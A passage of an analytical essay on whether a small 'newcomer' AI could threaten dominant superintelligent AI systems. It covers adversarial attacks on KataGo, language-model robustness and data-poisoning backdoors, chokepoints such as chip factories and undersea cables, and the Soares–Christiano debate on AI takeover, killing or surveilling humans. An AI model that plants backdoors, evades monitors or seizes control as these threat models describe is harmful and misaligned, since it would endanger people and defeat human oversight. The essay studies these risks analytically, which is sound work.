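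Defenders have another advantage that does not depend on speed. Lohn points out that defenders can run large AI systems on their own networks and supply them with as much information as needed. An attacker inside someone else's network often has to use a smaller system or send data back and forth, and either may attract attention. A newcomer would face this problem on top of being less capable.

Some delays would remain. An update sent to every machine at once could do more damage than the newcomer could, so careful incumbents would test it and install it in stages. Lohn expects that AI systems would still have to consult one another about how their actions affect other systems, and that intelligence may not resolve conflicts between owners with different goals. Incumbents with common aims would have fewer such conflicts than rivals would.

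Replacing hardware may be the slowest step. Lohn notes that software can't always easily fix hardware flaws, and that a fix may make the machine slower or less useful. Incumbents that could rewrite all their software in a day might still need months or years to manufacture and deliver new chips and retire the old ones.

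## Have weaker AI systems beaten much stronger ones?

A head start helps the incumbents only with weaknesses they find. One might expect systems far above human ability to find most of their own weaknesses, or at least those a weaker system could use. The board game Go is a good test of this, because Go programs have been much better than any human for years and each game has a clear winner.

### The bad player that beat KataGo

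KataGo, a free Go program, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests promising moves, and the program follows many of them several moves ahead before choosing one. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) chose KataGo for *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* because it was the strongest publicly available program and they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. They trained other programs only to beat it. These attackers repeatedly played against copies of KataGo that no longer learned. They could query its network about any position but could not see the network's internal numbers. They played early, weak versions of KataGo first and moved on to stronger ones as they started to win.

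Training one attacker took about 20 days on a single V100, an older Nvidia chip. That is 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, or roughly the newcomer's share in the opening case. The attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without look-ahead, by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Once KataGo had a rule against early passing, this attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

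The team trained another attacker against KataGo with that rule in place, using 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. This attacker lets KataGo build a large ring of stones around a smaller group, then captures the whole ring. KataGo is much stronger than the best humans when it examines about 4,000 positions per move, but at that setting it lost 97% of games to this attacker. With ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a powerful home computer, it still lost 72%. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game and often dropped sharply only one move before it lost the ring.

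Yet the attacker is a poor Go player, and amateurs beat it. Skill therefore can't be a single number that predicts who usually wins, because the attacker would have to rank above KataGo, KataGo above the amateurs, and the amateurs above the attacker. "Superhuman" describes KataGo's results against ordinary opponents. Its exploitability is a separate quantity, defined as the average result the best possible opponent would get against it minus the result that opponent could get against perfect play. Nobody can calculate this for a game as large as Go, but a successful attacker's results give a lower bound.

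Humans can use the flaw too. A Go expert on the team studied the attacker's games, then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones. By contrast, Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) describes a match in which the world's strongest professional received two extra stones and a time advantage to make the chances roughly equal. Knowing about the flaw apparently helped far more than being the world's best player. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues knew, none of them had exploited the flaw.

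### Attempts to close the hole

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions where the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against the new version. The researchers then gave the attacker about 50% more training, and it won 47% of its games.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defenses, including later versions of this one. In the table, "positions" means the number of positions the defending program examined per move.

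| Defense | What it stopped | What still got through |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions | The original attacker, in every game | A new trick won 91% of games at 512 positions; a new ring attack won 56% at 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of alternating attack and defense | Earlier attackers, in all but a few percent of games | The last attacker won 42% at 65,536 positions; a newly trained one won 81% at 512 |
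| A different kind of neural network | The original attacker, in 97.5% of games at 512 positions | A retrained attacker won 78% at 65,536 positions |

The new trick in the top row, which did not involve rings, got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason in a position where the rule against repeating earlier positions kept it from recapturing. The different network was a transformer, the design behind most language models. KataGo's creator had suggested that the flaw might come from its convolutional network, which processes the board in small patches, but the transformer had the flaw too. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that only plays copies of itself may never have to learn about positions that neither side would enter. Incumbents that trained mainly this way could have the same problem.

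The attackers took fairly little computing power. The one that used the new trick took 6% as much as the program it beat, the last of the nine attackers took 26%, and the newly trained one took less than 5%.

Other results from the same experiments favor the defender. Stopping any particular attack took little computing power, and over the nine rounds, searching for new attacks took 18 times as much as learning to resist them. Looking further ahead also helped the defender. The newly trained attacker won 81% of games when the defending program examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it examined eight times as many. Incumbents with a thousand times the newcomer's resources could run many more rounds and look much further ahead than a small research group could.

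*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that a program mixing both kinds of network cut the old ring attacker's success rate from 70% to 24%, in tests that used 24 of the original games. But nobody had trained that attacker to beat this program, and retrained attackers defeated the other defenses.

KataGo's weakness to ring attacks had shrunk by 2026 but not disappeared. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, published that March, KataGo's creator said that the program now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, because the developers added many more examples by hand. But he called the issue "still unsolved" as a research problem. Rings can combine with other features of a position in so many ways that the network will still misjudge some rare combination. KataGo has since adopted transformers,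 and AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* reports fewer misreadings of complicated fights. However, that improvement is in ordinary play, and the ring attack beat the transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained, so the switch to transformers is not much reassurance by itself.

Go may be unusual, and results from other games are mixed. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested programs that play the fighting game Street Fighter. Training a program against a varied set of opponents generally made it harder to exploit, but a dedicated attacker eventually beat each program more than half the time. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) tested Solly, an AI that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. Dedicated attackers did well against an early version of Solly but had increasing trouble as its training went on. Solly's training method aims directly at a strategy that no opponent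 can exploit, whereas KataGo's aims at beating the latest version of KataGo. Incumbents could presumably choose the better method, though Liar's Poker is a far smaller game than Go, and the real world is far more complex than either.

### Do larger models resist attack better?

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models, which are less narrow than Go programs, become safer from attack as they grow. The researchers attacked models with between 7.6 million and 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. Most of the tasks were simple judgements, such as whether an email is spam, and the attacks added text meant to make the model answer wrongly.

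Size alone did not reliably protect models from attack. The smallest model that judged film reviews failed under almost every attack, while one with 12 billion parameters failed less than 20% of the time. But one spam-detecting model was easier to fool than another, despite being more than 50 times as large. Training models on examples of attacks worked much better. On several tasks, five rounds of this training cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds cut it to below 5% for models of every size.

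The researchers also measured how the cost of attack changes with spending on defense. Let D be the computing power that the defender spends on this training and A the amount the attacker needs to keep succeeding 2% of the time. For a model of fixed size, the results roughly follow

A = c × D^β,

where c and β are constants and β is below 1. If both sides double their spending, the attacker therefore succeeds more often. Garfinkel and Dafoe's ratio R, which is D / A, rises with D. If β were 0.5, a made-up but convenient value, the defender would have to spend a million times as much to make an attack a thousand times as expensive.

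This is discouraging for a defender that keeps the same model, but the curves for larger models are more favorable to the defender. Howe and colleagues conclude that if the trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large model will eventually take more compute than defending it. Larger models also resisted attacks better when the attack text appeared in a different position than in training, although none resisted reliably when it came at the very beginning. The trend comes from models far smaller than today's best, so it is weak evidence about superintelligence in either direction.

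The type of attack also matters. In *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), moving from a model of half a billion parameters to one of seven billion multiplied the resources needed for a demanding type of attack by about 20, but those needed for a less demanding type by only 2.8. The less demanding attack, which a weak attacker would prefer, still succeeded 94% of the time against the larger model, down from 99% against the smaller one. These models had much less protection than a leading company's products, and incumbents could add other defenses, such as a separate system that checks inputs and outputs.

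### Planting a flaw

An attacker may be able to plant a flaw in a model instead of finding one. Language models learn from huge amounts of text, much of it from the public web, and someone who controls a little of that text may be able to make a model misbehave whenever its input contains a particular phrase. Earlier researchers assumed that the attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the text, which would make larger models harder to corrupt because they learn from more text.

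*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 bad documents were enough to poison models of every size tested, even though the largest models learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 bad documents into the training text, and 100 were too few. The documents were meant to teach the models a harmless behavior, which was to produce gibberish after a certain phrase and behave normally otherwise.

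For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. One earlier study assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1%, which would be about 155,000 documents here. The newcomer could threaten the incumbents only by finding attacks of this type, which don't require more resources as the target grows.

It is much less clear that the result extends to serious harm. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the effect survives the safety training that companies give their models before release, and in a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a similar effect. More complicated misbehavior might also take more documents. The defender has an advantage because it can inspect both the text and the finished model after the attacker has made its choices. Incumbents might also not learn from anything that humans or a newcomer could have written recently.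 A flaw that somebody planted in their ancestors, when humans trained those models on the public web, would be harder to rule out.

### What a newcomer would lack

The Go experiments show that a system can be much better than its opponents and still not be safe from them. They don't come close to showing that a newcomer would find a comparable flaw in the incumbents.

The attackers used much less computing power than it took to train KataGo, but the newcomer might have an even smaller fraction of what the incumbents used. Suppose the newcomer has 0.1% of all computing power and the incumbents used 0.7% of it, for the same length of time, to train one of their systems. The newcomer could then match the original ring attack, which used 14% as much computing power as KataGo's training. If the incumbents used 10%, the newcomer would have only 1% of what their system took to train, a smaller fraction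 than in any of the attacks that beat a version of KataGo with substantial look-ahead.

Access is probably a bigger problem. The attackers in Go could play a frozen copy of their victim as often as they liked and lose thousands of games without consequence. A newcomer would be unlikely to have a copy of an incumbent, but it could practice on older published models, which would help if the incumbents had inherited their flaws. Go provides some support for this. The ring attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs that it had never played. People have since used ring attacks against several more. But a chance of a few percent is much less useful to an attacker that may get only one attempt.

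KataGo also could not respond to the attack. It did not remember earlier games and could not investigate why such a weak opponent kept steering toward the same odd shape. Tseng and colleagues suggest defenses that change while an attacker is still learning, which would deprive it of much of its practice. Incumbents could do this routinely, and could also hide how they work, watch for probing and retaliate. KataGo's long difficulty with the ring attack may be a poor guide to how fast they would repair a flaw, since Wu told Go Magic that in most weeks he spends only an hour or two maintaining the program.

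The best reason to doubt the comparison is that KataGo is superhuman only at Go. Wu pointed out that a person can often grasp the problem with rings after a few examples, while a network like KataGo's needs a great many. An incumbent that exceeds humans at nearly every cognitive task should also exceed them at learning from a few examples, so any flaw that an amateur could understand and avoid would probably not last long. The incumbent might still have flaws that no human could recognize, but a newcomer would have to find one without much help from its builders.

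Finally, KataGo lost only a game, and the poisoned models produced only nonsense. To threaten superintelligent incumbents, a newcomer would need to exploit a flaw that did far more damage.

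## What could a newcomer damage that AI incumbents need?

An engineered disease is the usual example of cheap damage on an enormous scale. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites an estimate that creating a new virus might cost about $100,000, while developing a vaccine against it could cost over $1 billion. That ratio of 10,000 to one is ten times the ratio estimated for North Korean missiles. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) mentions defenses other than vaccines that would work against many diseases at once, such as broad-spectrum antiviral drugs, less transmission indoors, and checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

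One study, published by RAND in 2025, suggests that attackers currently have the advantage over defenders in biology and that AI may increase it. How much AI adds is uncertain. OpenAI's 2025 model o3 did better than 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology lab procedures, but some experts argue that novices would still struggle to obtain equipment and controlled materials and to carry out the work. A newcomer AI might know far more than a novice, but it would still need a laboratory.

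### Harm to humans and harm to machines

*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, examines whether an institution run by AI systems could survive for millions of years. It quickly dismisses pandemics as a danger, because the AI systems would not run on biological hardware and their civilization would not need humans for anything.

A disease can therefore hurt the incumbents only if they care about humans or still depend on human labor. Otherwise, the share of what they value that an attack would destroy (d) is zero, and they would give up nothing to prevent even an attack that was sure to happen. If human welfare makes up a tenth of what they value, and refusing a demand brings a 20% chance that all humans die, they would give up to 2% of what they value to avoid that risk, which is twenty times the share of a newcomer with 0.1% of resources.

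Indifferent incumbents would thus be harder to threaten than kind ones. This weakens the case for such a weapon as protection for humans, because it works best against the systems they have least reason to fear. The builders would also be holding their own species hostage. Indifferent incumbents could even make the same threat against humans, since they could release a disease without risking anything they valued.

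Other disasters also differ in whom they hurt. Dust that blocked the sun for several years would starve most people, but Finnveden and colleagues think a well-prepared AI civilization could easily survive on nuclear power or stored energy. A long blackout today would hurt both people and AIs, because hospitals and water pumps use the same grid as data centers. Damage to AI software or chip factories would hurt AIs more than people. A newcomer that wanted to threaten indifferent incumbents without killing large numbers of people would mainly have to look for this last kind of damage.

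### What machines need

AI systems need electricity, chips, data centers, connections between the data centers, and software that works as intended. They might also want satellites. Losing any of the first five everywhere would eventually cripple the AIs, so an attacker can choose whichever is most fragile.

**Electricity.** Power grids rely on large transformers, which change the voltage between power plants, long-distance lines and users. The law firm Foley & Lardner cites a 2025 survey in which the average wait was 128 weeks for a power transformer and 144 weeks for the kind that connects a power plant to the grid. Part of the wait is a backlog of other orders, so incumbents that owned the factories could get transformers sooner by filling their own orders first. They could also store spares and put generators beside their data centers. A data center with its own power plant and fuel doesn't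 need the grid, but it depends on that one plant.

Chip production is probably the most concentrated of the incumbents' needs. In the first quarter of 2026, the Taiwanese company TSMC had 73% of the market for making chips that other companies design, according to a Counterpoint Research figure quoted by the website Live in the Future. Its share of the most advanced chips is even higher. The Stimson Center, an American think tank, expects most advanced chips to come from Taiwan for the foreseeable future because of the island's cluster of suppliers and skilled workers.

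TSMC is building factories outside Taiwan. In December 2025, Michigan Public (2025) reported plans for six in Arizona and expansion in Japan and Germany. The Arizona plan has since grown to twelve factories and $265 billion. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider*, an industry newsletter, estimates that processing a silicon wafer costs TSMC less than 10% more in Arizona than in Taiwan. Incumbents could therefore spread out their factories at little extra cost. Keeping a second set in reserve would be expensive, because equipment accounts for well over two-thirds of the cost of a wafer, and an idle factory needs almost as much equipment as a busy one.

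Spreading out factories also helps less if they all have the same supplier. The most advanced ones use lithography machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, sells. If an attacker stopped ASML's production, existing factories would keep running at first, but lost ones would be much harder to replace.

If a newcomer destroyed the chip factories, the damage would be slow because existing chips would keep working for years. If incumbents expected their stock of chips to triple in a year, as the world's did in 2025, but lost that year's production, they would end the year with a third of the chips they had planned for. That loss would be large for incumbents in a hurry or competing with one another, but small for patient incumbents with no rivals.

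**Data centers** are already much more spread out than chip factories. Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, has data centers in 39 regions around the world, according to Fortune (2026). Each region has at least three zones, and each zone has one or more data centers.

Undersea cables carry nearly all data between continents. Fishing gear and anchors cause most of the 150 to 200 cable faults a year, and traffic usually moves to other cables while ships make repairs. Cutting many cables at once would do more harm. A data center that lost its connections could still run the AI systems it already held, so incumbents would depend less on cables if each site had complete copies of those systems. But disconnected sites could not coordinate or warn one another of an attack.

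**Software.** Someone who interferes with the development of an AI system might plant a trigger phrase, as in the poisoning experiments, or give the system a hidden objective. Bengio and colleagues call such interference tampering. Researchers have trained models to pursue simple hidden objectives, but nobody has established that tampering is feasible in practice, and some researchers believe that security measures will be enough to prevent it. Tampering could do more damage when one model does many jobs, since its copies may all fail together, though there is still little evidence of such shared failures from systems in use.

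A newcomer might be able to fill orbits with debris by destroying satellites. When China destroyed one of its own satellites in 2007, it created more than 3,000 pieces large enough to track. In 1978 Donald Kessler and Burton Cour-Palais, then at NASA, warned that collisions between satellites could create debris faster than the atmosphere removes it. Air resistance clears low orbits within years, but debris in higher ones can stay for centuries. Incumbents on Earth could probably manage without satellites, since cables carry most of their data, but losing them might weaken surveillance or missile defense. Debris would also endanger spacecraft leaving Earth, though much less than satellites that stay in orbit.

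### Why copies protect against accidents

The main remedy in *AGI and Lock-in* for nearly every kind of damage is to keep copies. The simplest protection against small errors, such as a wrong digit in memory, is to store the same information several times and use the version that most copies share. The chance that random damage changes the majority falls exponentially with the number of copies. Computations can be protected the same way, and the duplicate hardware they need grows only with the logarithm of their length. A billion-step computation therefore needs about one and a half times as much duplication as a million-step one.

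This works only if the errors are independent. A meteor that hits a computer destroys every copy inside it, so the institution would have to keep its copies far apart. It would store its information, its AI systems and the resources it needed for recovery at many places on Earth and replace any that it lost. If each of n sites has a chance s of being destroyed, independently of the others,

chance of losing every site = s^n.

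If each of three sites has an independent 1% chance of being lost in a given year, the chance of losing all three that year is one in a million.

Few natural disasters are large enough to reach every site. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that natural disasters have about a one in 10,000 chance of causing human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse this century. The largest risks are asteroids, supervolcanoes and natural pandemics. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the whole world mainly by blocking the sun, and pandemics don't affect machines, so the risk to a prepared AI civilization should be lower.

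The sun will make Earth uninhabitable in about a billion years. By then an AI civilization could have spread to other stars. If survival were its only aim, a few neighboring solar systems would be enough, and messages between them would take only a few years.

The institution would lose everything only if the destruction were "synchronized across the world". Accidents almost never cause that, but an attacker can try to.

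### Copies under attack

In March 2026, Iranian drones hit two of the three zones in Amazon's AWS region in the United Arab Emirates and damaged one in Bahrain. The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services* explains that the zones in a region have separate power, cooling and networks so that customers can keep operating if one fails. Christian (2026) points out in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* that standard recovery plans assumed a local failure, such as a fire or a power cut, and broke down when several sites failed together. Banks, payment services and a large ride-hailing and delivery company had outages.

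Part of the problem was that the zones in a region are all within 100 kilometers of one another. That is far enough apart to keep one fire from damaging several zones, but a war can damage several at once.

In September, AWS said that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). The damage in Bahrain had spread over several zones and exceeded what the company had designed its backups to withstand. AWS lost a second zone there in April, while the first was still impaired, and six months after the first strikes it was still replacing equipment. An attacker therefore doesn't have to hit every site at once if it can destroy sites faster than the defender can repair them.

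Copies in other parts of the world helped contain the damage to Amazon as a whole. Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that, according to AWS, most customers had restored their operations in other regions. The strikes affected two of 39 regions, and the company plans to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure.

A newcomer would have to do much better than Iran. The next table uses made-up probabilities to compare accidents with two kinds of attack. In the first, the attacker strikes every site and has an independent 90% chance of destroying each one. In the second, the attacker has a 5% chance of finding a flaw that disables every site at once.

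| Number of sites | All lost to accidents in one year (1% each) | All lost to separate strikes (90% each) | All lost to a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 90% | 5% |
| 3 | One in a million | 73% | 5% |
| 10 | Practically zero | 35% | 5% |
| 39 | Practically zero | 1.6% | 5% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 0.003% | 5% |

Keeping copies at three sites protects very well against accidents but poorly against a strong attacker. With a hundred sites, even an attacker that nearly always succeeds will almost certainly miss one. The defender needs only one surviving copy, while the attacker has to destroy them all, including any whose location it doesn't know. This is the reverse of the position in missile defense.

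A single surviving copy preserves information but not computing capacity. In the third column, the incumbents lose 90% of their data centers on average, however many they have. They would still own about a hundred times as much as a newcomer with 0.1% of resources. If their factories survived and they could triple their capacity every year, they would recover in about two years. Patient incumbents might hardly care about the delay, but an incumbent with a powerful rival might not have two years to recover.

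Extra copies do not protect against a shared flaw, and they can make matters worse, because a faithful copy of a corrupted program is also corrupted. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that error correction ensures that computers store data and run programs correctly, but cannot prevent harm that results from running them correctly. Incumbents could restore an earlier version if they had kept one offline from before the corruption. Finnveden and colleagues name cybersecurity as their main uncertainty about how much control a dominant institution would need, because a hack might cause worldwide problems in a highly centralized world but not in a less centralized one.

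Biological viruses evolve through copying errors. Error correction can make such errors extremely rare in computers, so computer viruses are unlikely to arise by accident. But an attacker who designs a virus doesn't need copying errors, and a world of nearly identical machines would give that virus many similar targets.

Every extra copy of an AI model is also another one that somebody could steal, a risk that physical disasters don't show. Christian writes that some of Amazon's customers could not move their data to a working region abroad because their countries' laws required them to keep it at home. Rival incumbents might similarly refuse to store copies on one another's territory, which would leave each of them more geographically concentrated than a single incumbent that could use the whole world.

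Incumbents could make each site harder to destroy as well as add more sites. The UAE is considering underground data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. In the calculation above, reducing the chance of a successful strike from 90% to 50% would cut the chance of losing all ten sites from 35% to 0.1%. It would also nearly halve the average loss of capacity, which adding more sites would not do if the attacker could strike them all.

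### Early and late incumbents

How much a newcomer could damage depends heavily on when it acts. Early on, incumbents might already control most of the world's industry but still run it with the same kinds of factories and workers as today. Later, they would have automated factories in many places, perhaps including some off Earth.

A deadly pandemic could harm early incumbents even if they were indifferent to humans, because it could halt the supply of new chips without damaging any machines. Chip factories are highly automated, and TechInsights puts labor at less than 2% of their costs, but production might still stop if those workers were lost and nobody else could repair the machines. The factories also depend on people who mine materials, maintain power lines and drive trucks.

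The incumbents would presumably see this danger and try to replace the workers they most depend on. Robots that could do the essential jobs would be enough at first, even if slower or more expensive than people. Replacing these workers would also remove one reason for indifferent incumbents to keep humans alive.

Building new factories takes longer than copying software. TSMC announced its Arizona project in 2020 and reached high-volume production at the first factory there in late 2024, about four years later. A thousandfold advantage in investment might give incumbents a head start no longer than that. If they built at the pace of human companies, they might still depend on a few factories when the first dangerous newcomer appeared. Superintelligent incumbents would probably build much faster, though they would have to start with existing machines and supply chains.

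*AGI and Lock-in* is mainly about the late period. It assumes that AI systems can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, and it does not claim that very stable institutions would be possible as soon as such systems exist. Its argument that machines can survive almost any disaster therefore does little to show that incumbents would be safe when they have only just taken over.

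Distance would protect late incumbents from most physical attacks. If their sites were light-years apart, a weapon launched from Earth would take years to reach the nearest, and a warning sent at the speed of light would arrive before any slower weapon. But corrupted software could travel as fast as the warning. Sites could refuse to run programs from elsewhere, though they would then have to make their own improvements and repairs. By this stage, a newcomer's best hope would probably be a flaw that all the sites had carried with them.

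A weapon based on unknown physics might defeat even these defenses. The usual example is vacuum decay, which Jordan Stone included among the dangers to a galactic civilization. It would spread at nearly the speed of light, so distant copies would get almost no warning. Nobody knows whether anyone could trigger it. Measurements of the Higgs boson and the top quark suggest that the vacuum may not be permanently stable, but that it should last far longer than the age of the universe. Natural cosmic rays have also collided at much higher energies than any accelerator can reach without setting off a collapse. Finnveden and colleagues count natural universe-wide events, not weapons, among the few things that could end a dominant institution, but they know of none that standard cosmology predicts. A newcomer would have to discover and build such a weapon while being watched by systems that were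 probably better at physics, and it could hardly prove that the weapon worked without using it.

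## Could superior systems stop the attack, and at what price?

A newcomer would need time to build a weapon or find a flaw, and the incumbents could use that time to find the newcomer. In 2023, Paul Christiano and Nate Soares, another AI alignment researcher, disagreed about how hard this would be, in Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?* and its comments.

### Kill, harden or watch

Soares argued that an AI that cared nothing about humans might still have reasons to kill them. Living things contain energy it could use, and people who had built one superintelligence could build a second, which might cause trouble for the first even if humans alone could not. To protect itself, the AI could make all its infrastructure robust to whatever humans built next, or monitor people closely enough to catch every attempt despite their best efforts to subvert the monitoring. Soares thought killing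 them would be easier than either.

Christiano objected that Soares had not quantified any of this. He agreed that killing most people might be the easiest way for a weak AI to win a conflict, but he thought a very powerful AI would save a negligible amount by doing so. In this context, he guessed that a civilization could get the risk well below one in a billion for much less than a trillionth of its resources. He noted that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Human societies would willingly spend far more than that on many goals, including treating fictional characters well.

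Another commenter, replying to Soares about monitoring, argued that several superintelligent AI police for every human would use little energy compared with what human bodies use. The police could also help run the places where people lived. They would need no special technology, because the AI society would already use the same secure machines everywhere else.

Soares replied to Christiano that the essay was only about an AI with no concern for humans at all, and that he had not thought much about the details. He did not defend his claim about monitoring. The two positions are partly compatible. A completely indifferent AI would choose whichever option used the fewest resources, even if it saved only a trillionth of them, while an AI with a slight reason to keep humans alive would use some of its resources to police them. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?*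 reprints a longer exchange in which Christiano estimated that humans would devote more than a millionth of their resources to what weaker creatures want. He saw no good reason to be confident that AI systems would be a million times less kind. Soares doubted that human kindness works this way, and thought an AI's version of it would probably not keep people alive.

Watching people may take only a small share of the resources an AI would give up by sparing them. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that keeping humans alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month. With that delay, the AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach, but possibly a thousand times Christiano's figure for protection.

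Some readers doubted that a second superintelligence would matter. One commenter on Soares's essay argued that a superintelligence is much better than humans at building more superintelligences, so it should worry mainly about whether its own successors will share its goals. Someone replied that it could have both problems. The commenter answered that human-built AIs would matter only if abilities stopped rising soon after superintelligence, so that the leader could not pull far ahead. This assumes that a newcomer has to keep up with the leader to be dangerous. In a related discussion, another participant was confident that a hundred soldiers would be barely a nuisance to an army of a billion, but much less confident that the same would be true of a smaller AI facing one with a trillion times its computing power.

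### What a trillionth would buy

Nobody in the exchange showed how they reached their figures, but we can check what such a budget would allow. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that eight Nvidia A100 chips, released in 2020, probably do at least as much computation as a human brain. A server with eight of them draws up to 6.5 kilowatts. Suppose one such server can run one watcher about as able as a human guard.

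| Energy the civilization uses | A trillionth of it | Watchers it could run |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's current use, about 20 trillion watts | 20 watts | None |
| All the sunlight that reaches Earth | About 170 kilowatts | About 27 |
| The sun's whole output | About 380 trillion watts | About seven for every person |

Christiano's figure is therefore plausible for a civilization that captures most of the sun's energy, but much too low for one that still depends on Earth's power plants. The comparison with human bodies also holds only with better hardware than today's. A body uses about 100 watts, so one of these servers uses as much power as 65 people. If watchers were as efficient as the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts, five of them would together use as much power as the person they guarded.

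Watching everyone would be expensive for early incumbents. Giving each of eight billion people one AI watcher would take 64 billion A100 chips, about a thousand times the computing power of all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. If that total kept tripling every year, the watchers' share would take more than ten years to fall to 1%. Finnveden and colleagues nevertheless expect such surveillance to become affordable, because computation has become six to 300 times cheaper per decade and advanced AI would probably speed this up.

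The incumbents could start by watching the people most able to build a newcomer. If a million people had the necessary skills, watching them all would take about an eighth of the computing power that existed at the end of 2025. But the incumbents would have to identify those people, and a good AI tutor could give more people the same skills.

The other half of Christiano's estimate, the one-in-a-billion chance, depends more on whether the watchers all miss the same things than on how many there are. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that every watcher has the same blind spot and that some group of humans finds and exploits it, the total risk is at least one in a million, a thousand times Christiano's figure, however many watchers there are.

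*AGI and Lock-in* proposes several ways to keep AI systems reliable. An institution could often reset them to a well-tested state, or give many copies slightly different experiences and follow the majority. Like backups, these measures protect against random errors but not against a flaw that all the copies share. Tests might also miss such a flaw, because an AI system could behave well until it received an input that its testers could not produce, such as the factors of a certain very large number. The institution would then have to supervise the system whenever it received an unfamiliar input of this kind, or learn to read its internal workings well enough to find the flaw.

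Christiano also wrote about trouble from humanity, which is easier to prevent than trouble from an AI that humans have built. The difference doesn't matter if the police stop people from building such an AI. If they fail, the incumbents face one that may think much faster than its builders and may be able to copy itself.

### How a dominant institution would control outsiders

*AGI and Lock-in* gives the fullest argument that incumbents could protect themselves. The argument concerns a single institution that has uncontested military and economic power, can make as many loyal AI systems as it likes, and wants to stay in power. Loyal systems do all the work it needs, so nobody can hurt it by going on strike. Outsiders can hurt it only by taking action, and it has more than enough loyal systems to watch what they do. A serious attempt to bring it down would probably take many steps, some of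 them obviously dangerous. The institution would sometimes miss one, but it could make each mistake it noticed less likely to happen again.

The institution could also replace the whole population with loyal AI systems, but Finnveden and colleagues think this is far more than stability requires. Even a watcher for every person is probably unnecessary. They think the institution may have to control only military capabilities, unauthorized travel to parts of space it does not govern, and possibly the spread of certain ideas. A group that escaped into space could build a civilization strong enough to threaten the institution, though this would matter less once the institution had occupied everything within reach. Ideas would be dangerous only in unusual cases, for example if some argument could make the institution's AI systems disloyal.

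A watcher may not understand what a more capable AI is doing, so the institution might have to stay at the cutting edge of AI, if necessary by banning anything better. Incumbents are by definition ahead in general ability, but a newcomer could still be ahead of them in some narrow field. A watcher that sees everything can also still lose, as KataGo did even though every stone its attacker played was visible.

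### Prevention: finding the chips

To stop anyone from training a newcomer, the incumbents would have to detect unapproved chips, electricity use or training runs. A newcomer as large as the one in the opening case would be hard to hide. With cooling, 20,000 chips draw about 28 megawatts, as much as roughly 20,000 American homes, and nearly all of that energy leaves the building as heat.

The chips themselves are harder to track, because the newcomer needs such a small share of them. An inventory that accounted for 99.9% of the world's chips could still miss every chip the newcomer uses. Its builders could also split the chips into groups of eight across 2,500 sites, each drawing about as much power as an electric car charging at home. Training over ordinary internet connections would be slower, though, and the incumbents could look for the traffic between the sites.

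Better training methods would make a newcomer harder to find each year. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every nine months, as Pilz, Heim and Brown reported for image recognition, a system that takes 20,000 chips to train today would take about two in ten years. Incumbents that looked only for large training runs would then miss it. People working in secret would probably make much slower progress, and the system would be ten years out of date. It would be dangerous only if the incumbents had left a weakness it could exploit.

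The incumbents could avoid much of this search by controlling the factories. Chips wear out, so people who could not buy new ones would eventually have none. A commenter on Soares's essay suggested a harsher version, in which the AI destroys all human technology but leaves the people alive. The commenter argued that humans have changed little biologically in 200,000 years, and that eight billion cavemen could not build a rival superintelligence any time soon. But most people now depend on a global supply chain to survive, so many would die anyway.

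Prevention would fail more quickly if the builders already had a trained model. The 64 chips needed to run a saved copy of Kimi K3 draw only about 90 kilowatts, so the incumbents would have to find a much smaller installation or keep the model away from anything it could use as a weapon. That could mean controlling laboratories and orders for synthetic DNA to prevent a disease attack, but preventing a software attack would mean controlling every connection to the incumbents' networks, including those through people.

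### Hardening: defenses that don't need to find anyone

Hardening works even against a newcomer that nobody has found, so being small and efficient does not protect the newcomer from it. The incumbents have to find their own weaknesses instead. Hardening fails if they miss a weakness from which damage can spread, or if they know about one and cannot remove it.

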